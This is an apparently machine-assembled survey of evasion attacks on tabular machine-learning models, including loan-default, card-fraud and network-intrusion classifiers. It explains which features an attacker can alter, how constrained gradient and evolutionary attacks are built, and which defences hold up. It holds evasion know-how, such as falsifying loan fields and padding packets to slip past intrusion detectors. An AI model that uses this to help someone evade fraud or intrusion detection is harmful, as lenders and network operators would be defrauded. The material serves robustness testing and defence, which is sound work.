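# Which Input Features an Attacker Can Modify, and How Integrity Constraints and Watermarks Limit Manipulation

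## Which inputs an attacker can change, and why some are out of reach

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Such a system uses a model, which takes a list of values describing a case and returns an answer. A bank's model might take the size of a loan, the applicant's income and the number of missed payments, and predict whether the applicant will default. Each value is a feature, as are sensor readings in a water plant, packet counts on a network and the pixels of a photograph. The model learns from past cases which combinations of values go with which answer, and the surface that divides one answer from another is its decision boundary.

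In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* attributes the weakness to the model learning only an approximation of the boundary its designers intended. The attacker searches for an input that crosses the learned boundary without crossing the intended one. Spammers have long done this by trial and error, misspelling words that filters associate with spam and adding words typical of ordinary mail. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004. They credit two groups working independently in 2013 with the method that later attacks refined. The attacker computes how the model's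 output responds to a small change in each feature, then moves the features in the direction that produces the error.

Much of the later work used images, where an attacker can plausibly alter every pixel a little. A limit on the total change, called the perturbation budget, keeps the altered image looking like the original. Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when they attack every input.

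An attacker cannot always change every input. A loan applicant, for example, can type a different income into the form but cannot rewrite the credit bureau's file. Features that a given attacker can change are mutable for that attacker, and the rest are immutable. Which features are mutable depends on the attacker as well as the data, since a clerk at the credit bureau could alter the entry that the applicant cannot.

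### The formal condition

Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, wrote the restriction down for tables that mix numbers and categories. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be the original input, $y$ its correct label and $M$ the model. The attacker looks for an input $x^*$ with $M(x^*) \neq y$ whose distance from $x$ stays below a budget $\lambda$. Let $I$ be the set of positions that hold immutable features. The attack must then satisfy

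$$x^*_i = x_i \quad \text{for every } i \in I.$$

They call an $x^*$ that meets this condition feasible. In code, the condition amounts to a mask that sets the proposed change to zero at every position in $I$ at each step of the attack.

A feasible record can still be unbelievable, so Mathov and colleagues add a second condition, consistency, which requires the probability of $x^*$ among genuine records with the label $y$ to exceed a small threshold. A record in which the year of death precedes the year of birth fails this condition, even if the attacker could write to both fields. Other researchers use explicit domain constraints for the same purpose. These are rules that every real input obeys, such as a type, a range or an equation between features.

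The condition on $I$ applies to the model's input vector, which belongs to feature space. Attackers act in problem space, on the real objects (programs, packets, loans) from which software computes the vector, and what they change there does not correspond one-to-one with the vector's entries. For example, loan applicants do not enter their debt-to-income ratio on the form, but they can lower it by overstating their income. A correct $I$ has to leave out every feature that the attacker can change indirectly in this way. The attacker is also constrained because one real change can alter several features. Asking for a larger loan, for instance, also raises the monthly instalment.

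### Why a feature is out of reach

Some features record past events, which an attacker cannot change. A borrower who missed three payments last year cannot go back and pay on time, and Mathov and colleagues list a customer's history of financial transactions among their examples of immutable data. But the borrower can still add new events, so a count of payments missed "in the last twelve months" can change as new payments come due and old ones fall outside that period.

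Other features take their value from a physical process or from another party. A patient cannot choose their blood type, for example. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit models, assumes that a borrower can influence the stated income and the loan's purpose, amount and term, but cannot edit credit-bureau records or the platform's internal scores. That assumption holds only as long as the other party keeps its systems secure, which the lender usually cannot check.

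An integrity mechanism may also protect a feature. *Security and Privacy* explains that integrity, in security engineering, means allowing only those with authority to create or modify information. For example, a bank's database can deny customers permission to write to the field that holds an account's opening date. Software enforces this restriction, so an attacker can bypass it with a stolen password or by exploiting a bug.

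The last reason is that the attacker could change the feature, but doing so would defeat the purpose of the attack. A spam message that sells pills needs a link to the shop. Deleting the link would get the message past the filter, but the spammer would lose the sale. This constraint is weaker if the attacker can find a substitute, such as a link through a redirection service, which may work just as well.

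Published lists of immutable features often include features that an attacker could change. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, count a feature as immutable if it is inherently unchangeable or if it should not be altered for ethical or practical reasons. Their examples include age, gender and ethnic group, and they argue that changing such a feature to influence a loan decision would build bias into the test. That may be a good rule for researchers, but an attacker doesn't have to follow it. If an applicant lies about age on a web form that nobody checks, a test that holds age fixed will miss the attack and make the model look safer than it is. Age becomes hard to falsify when the lender checks the date of birth against a passport.

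### Changes that someone notices

An applicant can still type a false date, but the passport check makes it likely to be discovered. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) treats unchangeable and checked fields alike when it bars its simulated attacker from "immutable or highly audited fields", which does no harm for many tests. However, the two protections fail differently. An attacker who cannot write to a feature cannot give the model a false value for it. If the attacker can write to the feature, protection depends on the check running every time and catching the change before the decision takes effect, and on somebody acting on the result.

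Checks also miss some attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector reports, so a detector with 90% recall misses one attack in ten. Recall usually falls against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attackers when first published and then failed against stronger ones.

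A message authentication code lets a receiver detect whether data was changed in transit. It is a short tag that the sender computes from the data and a secret key. The receiver, who holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ. Someone without the key can alter the data but cannot compute a matching tag.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in a signal, input or model that its owner can test for later. It is embedded in the data, while an authentication code is stored or sent alongside the data. Owners often want a watermark to survive alteration so that they can prove where a copy came from, but a fragile watermark is designed to break when the data changes, so that its loss reveals tampering.

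An authentication code protects a reading only in transit. If a sensor measures the wrong thing, or an attacker heats the thermometer, the false reading still arrives with a valid tag. In a replay attack, someone sends old, genuine sensor readings in place of the current ones, and the old tags still match unless the sender included a counter or timestamp. Another defense, designed for control systems, is private excitation, in which the defender adds a small, secret random signal to the system's commands. Current readings carry traces of the current signal, which older recordings lack.

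### How much a list of immutable features is worth

An example shows the effect of freezing some features. Suppose a detector computes a weighted sum of four features, with weights 2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5, and raises an alarm when the sum is above zero. A malicious input scores 0.6. The attacker wants to lower the score to zero but can change each feature by at most 0.2 in either direction (the perturbation budget).

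| Feature | Weight | Largest fall in the score from a move of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.4 |
| Second | −1 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| All four | | 1.0 |

If all four features are mutable, the attacker raises the second, whose weight is negative, and lowers the others. The score falls by 1.0 to −0.4, and the detector does not raise an alarm. If only the second and third are mutable, the score can fall by no more than 0.3, so it stays at 0.3 or above and the detector still raises an alarm.

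For any linear score with weights $w_i$ and a limit of $\epsilon$ on each feature, the largest possible shift is

$$\epsilon \sum_{i \notin I} |w_i|.$$

The attacker in the example needs $\epsilon = 0.12$ to silence the alarm if they can change every feature, and $\epsilon = 0.4$ if they can change only the second and third.

Without the limit of 0.2, the attacker can lower the third feature by 1.2, which takes enough off the score (0.6) without changing the first or fourth feature. Raising the second feature by 0.6 has the same effect. A list of immutable features therefore protects the model only if the mutable features are also limited or carry no weight. A tester need not pick these limits arbitrarily. If the third feature is a proportion, for example, it must lie between 0 and 1, so it can fall by at most 1. That lowers the score by 0.5, and the attacker has to get the remaining 0.1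 from the second feature.

The experiments of Mathov and colleagues come close to the case without a limit. They attacked models on records of loan applicants (22 of 52 features immutable), intensive-care patients (81 of 126) and Airbnb listings (48 of 157). They capped the number of altered features at the number of mutable ones, so the attack could alter all of these as long as each stayed within its own legal values. It succeeded on 98.2%, 94.4% and 99.8% of 500 records from each set, and needed to alter only 2.3, 3.5 and 5.3 features on average. Immutability gave the patient records very little protection, even though it covered almost two thirds of their features.

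Those success rates were measured on a neural network that the researchers built as a stand-in for the real targets, which were models made of decision trees. When they tried the successful examples on the targets, 14–38% still worked. That rose to 30–61% when they chose the attack's features by their importance to the target. The same features were frozen in both tests, so the drop from the first figures reflects the imperfect match between stand-in and target.

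Freezing features greatly weakened an attack tested by Zeng and colleagues. They attacked a neural network that detects fraud in IEEE-CIS, a public set of online card payments, changing each rescaled feature by at most 0.1. When the attacker could change every feature, an average of 93.7 records per run changed the model's answer and still passed the validity rules. A mask that left the attacker only the fields a payer can influence cut that average to 4.3. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well a model ranks rare frauds above ordinary payments, was 0.433 without an attack, 0.079 under the attack without a mask and 0.412 with the mask.

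On a set of loan records, however, the same kind of mask gave no protection. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the overlap between the features an attacker can modify and the features the model relies on, which the sum in the linear formula measures. Training the model only on immutable features would eliminate this overlap, but Mathov and colleagues call that approach naive. It excludes useful features such as the amount of a payment, which a fraudster can easily choose but which helps detect fraud.

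### How often researchers ask

Not all studies of such attacks specify a mask. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on models of tabular data. All 53 measured how often the attack succeeds. In their design or evaluation, 33 considered mutability, meaning which features an attacker can change, 38 considered structural rules such as types and ranges, and 28 considered relations between features. Only 13 studies handled all three.

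Even the count of 33 is generous here, because it includes any study that kept some features fixed, whether or not that choice fits a particular attacker. Five of the studies changed only features with little functional role, to keep the attack realistic. The reviewers warn that this also shrinks the space the attack can search and may make it weaker than a real one.

Defences received less attention than constraints. Only 19 of the 53 studies tested their attack against a defence, and 15 of those tested just one. Most often this was adversarial training, in which developers train the model on correctly labelled adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. One group based its network intrusion detector on the division between features, combining the predictions of separate models for features an attacker can modify directly, features that depend on others and features that are immutable.

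Newer work has the same omission. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models that classify a new table row using labelled examples supplied with it. The data are network traffic records, and the attacker may alter every feature the researchers kept. The paper lists this assumption among its limitations, along with a largest budget that may be unrealistic for some network features. An attacker who can change every feature can in principle do at least as well as one who can change only some, so such results tend to overstate what a real intruder could achieve within the same budget. Measuring the overstatement would require repeating the attack with a mask.

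## Loan applications: fields the lender fills in or can check

Lending Club, an American online lender, published its records of approved loans, including whether each borrower repaid. Researchers call the set LCLD and use it to test attacks on credit models. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, turned the records into a prediction task. They kept only loans that the borrower had repaid in full or that Lending Club had written off (about one in five), and removed every field that the lender would not have known when the borrower applied. After further cleaning, each loan had 47 input features. The attacker in their tests is an applicant whom the model correctly identifies as a likely defaulter and who wants it to predict repayment.

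### Who sets each field

| Who sets the value | Examples | How the applicant can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Loan amount, term, purpose, stated income | By filling in the form differently |
| A credit bureau | Number of open accounts, total number of accounts | Only by opening or closing accounts before applying |
| The lender | Interest rate, internal risk scores | Only indirectly, through other answers |
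| A formula | Monthly instalment | By changing the amount or the term |

Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 of the 47 features as immutable because Lending Club controls them. The applicant can change many of the others, sometimes without lying. For example, someone who asks for 9,000 dollars instead of 10,000 is truthfully stating how much they want to borrow, so the lender has nothing to check. The lender can check a stated income, however, by asking for payslips or a tax return.

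The lender computes the monthly instalment $I$ from the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the term in months $T$:

$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of 332.14 dollars. If an attack lowers only the amount, to 9,000 dollars, the record still shows an instalment of 332.14, which doesn't match the new loan terms. The attack must also change the instalment to 298.93. Extending the original loan to 60 months at the same rate would require an instalment of 222.44.

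A real applicant doesn't need to know the formula, because the lender's software calculates the matching instalment when they enter a different amount. The formula mostly constrains researchers who edit the model's input vector directly, since one careless edit produces an impossible record. But it also rules out some combinations that an unrestricted attack might use, such as a large loan with a tiny instalment over a short term.

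### Writing the rules down

Simonetto and colleagues distinguish four types of constraint. Immutability constraints keep a feature at its original value, and boundary constraints set its minimum and maximum. Type constraints restrict it to, for example, whole numbers or a list of categories. Relation constraints link several features, as the instalment formula does. For LCLD, the team specified 94 boundaries (the minimum and maximum of each feature in the training data) and 10 relations, seven of them non-linear, in addition to the 19 immutable features.

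A short grammar covers all four types. A rule, written $\omega$, takes one of these forms:

| Form | When a record obeys the rule |
|---|---|
| $\omega_1 \wedge \omega_2$ | It obeys both of two simpler rules |
| $\omega_1 \vee \omega_2$ | It obeys at least one of them |
| $\psi_1 \succeq \psi_2$ | A comparison between two numerical expressions holds |
| $f \in \{\psi_1,\dots,\psi_k\}$ | The feature $f$ has one of the listed values |

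The sign $\succeq$ stands for any of $<, \le, =, \neq, \ge, >$. An expression $\psi$ is a constant $c$, a feature $f$ of the changed record, the original value $x_i$ of the $i$-th feature, or two expressions joined by one of the four arithmetic operations ($\oplus$).

The attack has to measure how badly a record breaks each rule, so Simonetto and colleagues convert each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

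| Type | Example | Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutability | Open accounts stay as they were | $f_i = x_i$ | $\lvert f_i - x_i \rvert$ |
| Boundary | The loan is at least 1,000 dollars | $f \ge 1000$ | $\max(0,\ 1000 - f)$ |
| Type | The term is 36 or 60 months | $f \in \{36, 60\}$ | $\min(\lvert f-36 \rvert, \lvert f-60 \rvert)$ |
| Relation | Open accounts do not exceed all accounts | $f_1 \le f_2$ | $\max(0,\ f_1 - f_2)$ |

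When two rules are joined by "and", their penalties are added together, and when they are joined by "or", only the smaller penalty counts. If the software works in dollars, the 9,000-dollar loan with the old instalment has a penalty of 332.14 − 298.93 = 33.21.

Writing these rules by hand takes time and knowledge of the business. *CaFA* (2025) describes a system that finds them automatically, using methods that database researchers developed for discovering integrity constraints in stored data. Its attack, TabPGD, changes a record, and the system then adjusts the result to satisfy the mined constraints. In tests on three datasets and two model architectures, CaFA produced valid adversarial examples more often than earlier attacks and changed few features. Its constraints also scored better than those of earlier work on soundness (roughly, whether genuine records satisfy them) and completeness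 (whether they exclude impossible records). Mined rules can still reflect accidents of the sample. If no past borrower combined a high income with a very small loan, the system might rule out that combination even though a lender would accept it.

### Following the gradient

The 2021 framework includes a gradient attack called CPGD (constrained projected gradient descent). It extends PGD, a standard attack on image classifiers, which repeatedly changes the input so as to increase the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is. CPGD subtracts the penalties from that loss:

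$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \ell(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x, \omega),$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's score, $y$ the correct label and $\Omega$ the set of rules. Each round of the attack has three steps.

1. The attack computes how $\mathcal{L}$ responds to each mutable feature and moves the record a short way in the direction that increases it.
2. If the record is now further from the original than the perturbation budget allows, the attack pulls it back to the edge of the permitted region. This is the projection.
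3. A repair function corrects features whose rules the gradient could not handle.

Suppose the features run from 0 to 1 and the budget is an L2 (straight-line) distance of 0.5. Lowering the loan amount by 0.4 and raising the income by 0.4 covers a distance of 0.57, so the projection shrinks both changes to 0.35.

Plain PGD found no valid adversarial examples against the LCLD neural network. Repairing its output with a constraint solver didn't help, because the model then classified the repaired records correctly. CPGD succeeded on 9.85% of the loans.

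In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) suspected that CPGD was at fault rather than gradient attacks in general. CPGD shortens its steps on a fixed schedule and always starts from the original record. Their replacement, CAPGD, halves the step only when progress stalls and carries over part of the previous movement. It runs from both the original record and a random starting point within the budget.

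CAPGD also has a new repair operator, which enforces rules of the form $f = \psi$ by computing $\psi$ from the other features and writing the result into $f$. When the attack lowers the loan to 9,000 dollars, the operator sets the instalment to 298.93 in the same round. Because the repair comes after the projection, it can push the record outside the budget again, so a final test checks the distance as well as the rules and the model's output.

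When the researchers ran CAPGD without the repair, a model called TabNet kept a robust accuracy of 30.4% on LCLD, compared with 6.3% under the full attack. The repair made no measurable difference on phishing and hospital data, presumably because few rules in those datasets define one feature exactly in terms of others.

### Searching without a gradient

MOEVA (multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack), the other attack in the 2021 framework, needs only the model's predicted probability, so it also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

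The search starts with many copies of the original record. In each generation, it creates new records by exchanging blocks of features between pairs of existing ones, then randomly alters some of the mutable features. It scores every record on the predicted probability of default, the distance from the original and the total penalty, and tries to lower all three. A record survives if no other record is at least as good on all three and better on at least one, and the algorithm fills any remaining places with a varied selection. A record that breaks a rule slightly but looks very creditworthy can therefore survive alongside a valid but less convincing one, and exchanging features between them may produce a record that is both valid and convincing.

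MOEVA succeeded on 97.48% of the loans against the LCLD neural network and 41.51% against a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD first, because it takes only a few seconds, and then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. This made CAA up to five times faster than MOEVA alone.

### What the 2024 test found

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy tested these attacks on four datasets: LCLD, phishing web addresses, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients. They trained five neural network architectures designed for tables on each dataset, and let attacks change a record by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. They attacked only records in the class an attacker would want to escape, such as loans that ended in default. If an attack produced an invalid record, they counted the model's answer as correct.

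The table gives the share of defaulting LCLD loans that each model still flagged, in per cent.

| Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

CAPGD brought RLN down from 68.3% to 0.2%. Testing only with CPGD, under the same rules and budget, would have made all five models look robust. Even without an attack, each model missed at least 30% of the defaulting loans. STG held up much better than the others. It learns to ignore some of its inputs, and perhaps the applicant can't change most of the ones it keeps, though that would need checking.

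CAPGD had no effect on the botnet data, where all five models kept their full accuracy of 95–98%. Those records must satisfy 360 constraints, which the 2024 paper describes as linear, although 34 of them are classed as non-linear in the 2021 framework. CPGD had failed on the same data, and Simonetto and colleagues explained in 2021 that each constraint adds its own term to the loss. With 360 terms whose gradients point in different and sometimes opposite directions, the combined gradient is no longer a useful guide.

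MOEVA did better there, by a margin that depended on how long it ran. TabNet fell to 0.0% within the standard 100 generations, while RLN still appeared almost unaffected at that point.

| Botnet model | 100 generations | 200 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

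A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure. For RLN, that limit was 94 percentage points too high after 100 generations. The result for STG after 1,000 generations is better evidence of robustness, but a longer or more effective search could still find adversarial examples that this one missed.

The same paper contains another sign of attacks falling short. STG's measured robust accuracy on LCLD rose from 38.5% to 48.9% when the attack budget grew from 1 to 5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every change allowed under a budget of 1 is also allowed under a budget of 5. The attack must have missed adversarial examples in the larger region that it had found in the smaller one.

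### Cost and gain instead of distance

A distance of 0.5 has no obvious meaning for a loan applicant. If loan amounts run from 1,000 to 40,000 dollars and the software rescales them to between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.5 lets the applicant ask for 19,500 dollars less than they wanted. Someone who needs 30,000 dollars to pay off other debts gains little from approval for 10,500 dollars.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that researchers should not apply the limits used for images to tabular data. They say a change's cost to the attacker may matter more than whether anyone could notice it, and some successful attacks are worth more than others. They propose threat models that include cost and gain, such as one in which the attacker has a fixed budget, and report that defences designed against such attackers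 were effective on three datasets.

In its simplest form the idea is an inequality. Let $u(x^*)$ be what the attacker gains if the model accepts the changed record $x^*$, and $c(x, x^*)$ the cost of turning $x$ into $x^*$. The attack is worthwhile only if

$$u(x^*) > c(x, x^*).$$

Suppose a fraudster who never intends to repay can buy forged payslips for 500 dollars. The forgery is worth buying for a loan of 10,000 dollars but not for one of 400, even if the false income differs from the true one by the same amount in both cases. An applicant who does intend to repay has a different gain $u$, which might depend on the interest saved or on how badly they need the money. A lender would have to estimate these quantities, and wrong estimates could leave the model protected against the wrong people.

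An earlier attack by Kulynych and others, from 2018, represents versions of the record as points and the changes an attacker could make as links between them. Each link's length is the cost of that change, and the attack looks for the shortest route to a record that the model accepts. In the 2024 comparison, BF*, a search from this line of work, beat CAA in one of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, STG on LCLD. It won by 0.6 percentage points and took more than three times as long. BF* doesn't handle relations between features, which probably held it back on the other loan models.

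It can still make sense to limit distance because, as Simonetto and colleagues point out, people review some decisions by hand and may reject a record that looks odd. They kept the L2 distance because nobody had compared the proposed alternatives with one another or with human judgement. *FraudBench* limits how much each feature can change, which Zeng and colleagues call a stress test rather than a model of what an attack costs.

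*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, estimates that small changes to the inputs raise the expected loss on a loan portfolio by about 5%. A loan's expected loss is its probability of default multiplied by the amount owed and by the share the lender would not recover. The study's attack pushes every prediction towards error, so it also makes reliable borrowers look risky, which no applicant would want. The 5% is therefore a poor guide to how much dishonest borrowers would cost the lender.

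### How the test protocol changes the answer

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) extended the comparison to five datasets and more than 200 trained models. They measured robustness to attacks that ignore the domain constraints and to attacks that respect them. For models trained in the ordinary way, the two measurements were unrelated. They concluded that tests that ignore the constraints overstate robustness and can lead a developer to choose the wrong model or defence.

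*FraudBench* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. Zeng and colleagues ran CAPGD on one neural network for LCLD under several protocols, each with a budget of 0.1 per rescaled feature. The table shows how many valid records changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs, and the area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better).

| Protocol | Valid records that changed the prediction | Area under the curve |
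|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 0.308 |
| Attack ignores the constraints | 3.7 | 0.105 |
| Same attack, invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| Attack corrects the instalment after every step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| Same, and changes only fields a borrower can influence | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |

An attack that ignores the instalment formula rarely satisfies it by luck, so discarding the invalid records makes the model look almost as good as it is without an attack. But when the attack corrected the instalment as it went along, valid successes rose from about four to over two thousand. The model then ranked loans worse than a random ordering, which would score about 0.20 because a fifth of the loans ended in default.

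The last row shows that taking fields away from the attacker raised the number of valid successes. With only the instalment corrected, 73.2% of the changed predictions came from valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in total. With the borrower's limits added, the total was practically the same and every record was valid. The attack had probably been breaking other rules by altering credit-bureau fields that it didn't need. The same kind of restriction stopped most of the attacks on card payments, as the previous section described, but it didn't stop the attacks on loans because altering the amount, term, purpose and income was enough to change the model's prediction.

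The protocol can also change which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues attacked three kinds of model with Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. On LCLD, the tree-based model XGBoost ranked first when they ignored the constraints, and a combination of several models ranked narrowly first when they discarded invalid records. On card payments, the neural network went from first to last. They didn't test the tree-based models with attacks that respect the constraints from the start, although lenders commonly use such models. The best evidence for trees on LCLD is therefore MOEVA's 41.51% against the random forest in 2021.

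### What defences gain

The 2021 framework includes a defence that adds rules an attack must satisfy. For a pair of important features, Simonetto and colleagues give the model a new feature that records whether exactly one of the two is at or above its average. An attack that changes the loan amount may then have to change this new feature too. On the LCLD neural network, the added features lowered MOEVA's success rate from 97.48% to 80.43%.

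This would probably not hinder a real applicant, because the lender's software would compute the new features from whatever the applicant typed, just as it computes the instalment. Some of the gain may come from the model having learned from different inputs, and some only from the search having to keep more features consistent. The results partly fit the second explanation, since MOEVA needed 100 generations against the defended model to reach a success rate it had reached in 12 against the undefended one. A repair operator like CAPGD's could probably fill in such features automatically.

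Adversarial training has a better but uneven record. In the 2024 test, it raised robust accuracy against CAA on LCLD from 7.9% to 70.3% for TabTransformer and from 0.0% to 63.0% for RLN, but VIME reached only 10.4%. Training went wrong for STG and TabNet, whose accuracy on defaulting loans fell to 15.6% and 0.0% even without an attack. TabNet therefore predicted repayment for every defaulting loan. These figures cover only loans that ended in default, so a model that refused everybody would score 100%. A lender would also have to count the good applicants the trained model rejects.

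The benefit also depends on how much larger the attacker's changes are than those in the training examples. In the 2021 experiments, the researchers trained the LCLD neural network on MOEVA's examples within a distance of 0.05, then let MOEVA use a distance of 0.2. MOEVA's success rate fell only from 97.48% to 85.20%. The same procedure helped the random forest far more, reducing MOEVA's success rate from 41.51% to 3.90%.

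Simonetto and colleagues tried to improve on this in *TabularBench* by adding artificial records to the training data. Most combinations of model and dataset improved with at least one method of generating these records, but no method was best for all of them. Cutmix, a simple method that combines half the features of one record with half the features of another from the same class, was best in seven of 20 cases.

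A developer could also choose a different kind of model. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared neural networks with kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new record with the training data. They tested three tabular datasets, using CaFA to keep the attacks valid, and ran a larger set of tests on images. They concluded that kernel machines resist attacks better than neural networks without adversarial training. The tabular data covered personal income, bank marketing and phishing, so the result may not carry over to loans.

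In *FraudBench*, adversarial training raised the area under the curve on LCLD from 0.105 to 0.316 against an attacker limited to the borrower's fields, slightly above the undefended model's score without an attack. Clipping any value more than three standard deviations from the average takes less compute, but it left the score at 0.105. The attack moved each feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely produced a value extreme enough to clip. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of 9,000 dollars, the attacker could change the amount by at most 900 dollars.

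Zeng and colleagues used CAPGD both to train the defended model and to attack it, and left a broader comparison with MOEVA and CAA to future work. The score of 0.316 may therefore be too optimistic, since MOEVA succeeded against botnet models on which CAPGD had no effect.

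## Network traffic: measurements set by the other end of the connection

A network intrusion detector monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when a connection looks like an attack. Many detectors group the packets of one connection into a flow and describe it with a few dozen numbers, such as its duration, the number of packets sent each way, their sizes and the time between them, without using the packets' contents. Packets from the machine that opened the connection count as forward, and the replies count as backward. A model then classifies the flow as benign or malicious.

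Each end of a network connection determines some of the flow's measurements. Someone who attacks a web server decides what to send and when, but the size and timing of the replies depend on the server.

### Three degrees of control

Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, sorts flow features into three classes.

| Class | What sets the value | Example |
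|---|---|---|
| Directly controllable | The attacker's own machine | Number of packets sent |
| Indirectly controllable | The attacker's behaviour across many flows | Number of recent connections to the same server |
| Uncontrollable | The remote machine or the network in between | Size of the replies |

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) sorts the features of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded traffic, by whether an attacker can control them. It uses a corrected release because the original contained errors in the construction and labelling of flows. Its rule is that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol software frames the exchange. Under this rule, 42 of the 82 features are controllable, including forward packet counts, sizes and timing, the flow's duration, and totals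 and averages over both directions. The other 40 are fixed, including all backward-direction statistics, the protocol and the counts of TCP flags (markers in a packet's header that open, acknowledge or close a connection).

Some of these choices are debatable. Li classifies flag totals as directly controllable, and *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) describes a published attack that injects dummy packets with random flag settings. Zaro also treats the down/up ratio (which compares traffic in the two directions) as fixed, although an attacker can change it by sending more packets.

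Other tests let the attacker change too many features. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, the attacker could alter every feature, including those measured from the victim's replies. Zaro acknowledges that averages over both directions of traffic depend partly on those replies, and that an attacker can change these averages only by changing the forward packets.

### What padding changes

Suppose an attacker sends ten packets of 60 bytes and the server returns eight packets of 500 bytes. The attacker then pads each forward packet to 100 bytes, and the replies stay the same.

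| Feature (bytes) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total forward length | 600 | 1,000 |
| Mean forward packet | 60 | 100 |
| Shortest packet in the flow | 60 | 100 |
| Mean of all 18 packets | 255.6 | 277.8 |
| Standard deviation of all 18 packets | 218.6 | 198.8 |
| Mean backward packet | 500 | 500 |

The padding raises the overall mean but lowers the standard deviation, because it brings the forward packets closer in size to the replies. An attack that edits the feature vector directly might raise both, if that helped the attack. An attacker who can only pad these ten packets equally cannot raise both until the packets are much larger than the replies.

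Padding also cannot lower the overall mean while the forward packets are smaller than the replies. The attacker could lower it to 185.7 by sending ten more 60-byte packets, if the server didn't answer them. But that would double the forward packet count, which might look suspicious.

elShehaby and Matrawy call such side effects "collateral damage". An attacker who delays one packet to lengthen the largest gap also changes the flow's duration, its packets per second and its average gap. The attacker chose the delay for its effect on one feature, and the other changes may push the model's answer the wrong way.

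### Replies that the attacker can influence

The backward mean, the average size of the server's replies, depends on what the server sends. If the attacker requests a shorter page and the replies shrink from 500 bytes to 300, the backward mean falls to 300. How far an attacker can change the mean this way depends on the attack. Someone guessing passwords will usually get the same short refusal after every wrong guess, whatever else they change.

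Round-trip times are another doubtful case. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, give them as an example of features outside an attacker's control. In UNSW-NB15, one of the two traffic datasets they used, the round-trip feature is the sum of the server's delay in answering the opening packet and the client's delay in acknowledging that answer. An attacker can lengthen the second delay by waiting, but can't make the network faster by editing a packet. elShehaby and Matrawy list this feature among those that deliberate delays may change.

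An attacker who controls both ends of a connection can change the measurements in both directions. A bot (an infected machine that takes orders over the internet) often connects to a server run by its operator, who can pad the replies as easily as the requests. Zaro's data include botnet traffic, but the tests hold its backward features fixed too, so they may understate what a botnet operator could do.

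### How few features are enough

Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether restrictions of this kind stop attacks. One of their datasets was NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up set of 1999 traffic records with 41 features each. Their attack repeatedly picks the feature with the most influence on the model's output, changes it and applies the protocol's rules. For example, if it changes the service from TFTP, which uses UDP, to FTP, which uses TCP, it also changes the protocol to TCP and zeroes every feature that a TCP flow cannot have.

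The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, and in one run it changed only about four features on average. It often set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because most training records with that value were benign. A real attacker could rarely do this, since someone breaking into a file server has to use a protocol that the server supports.

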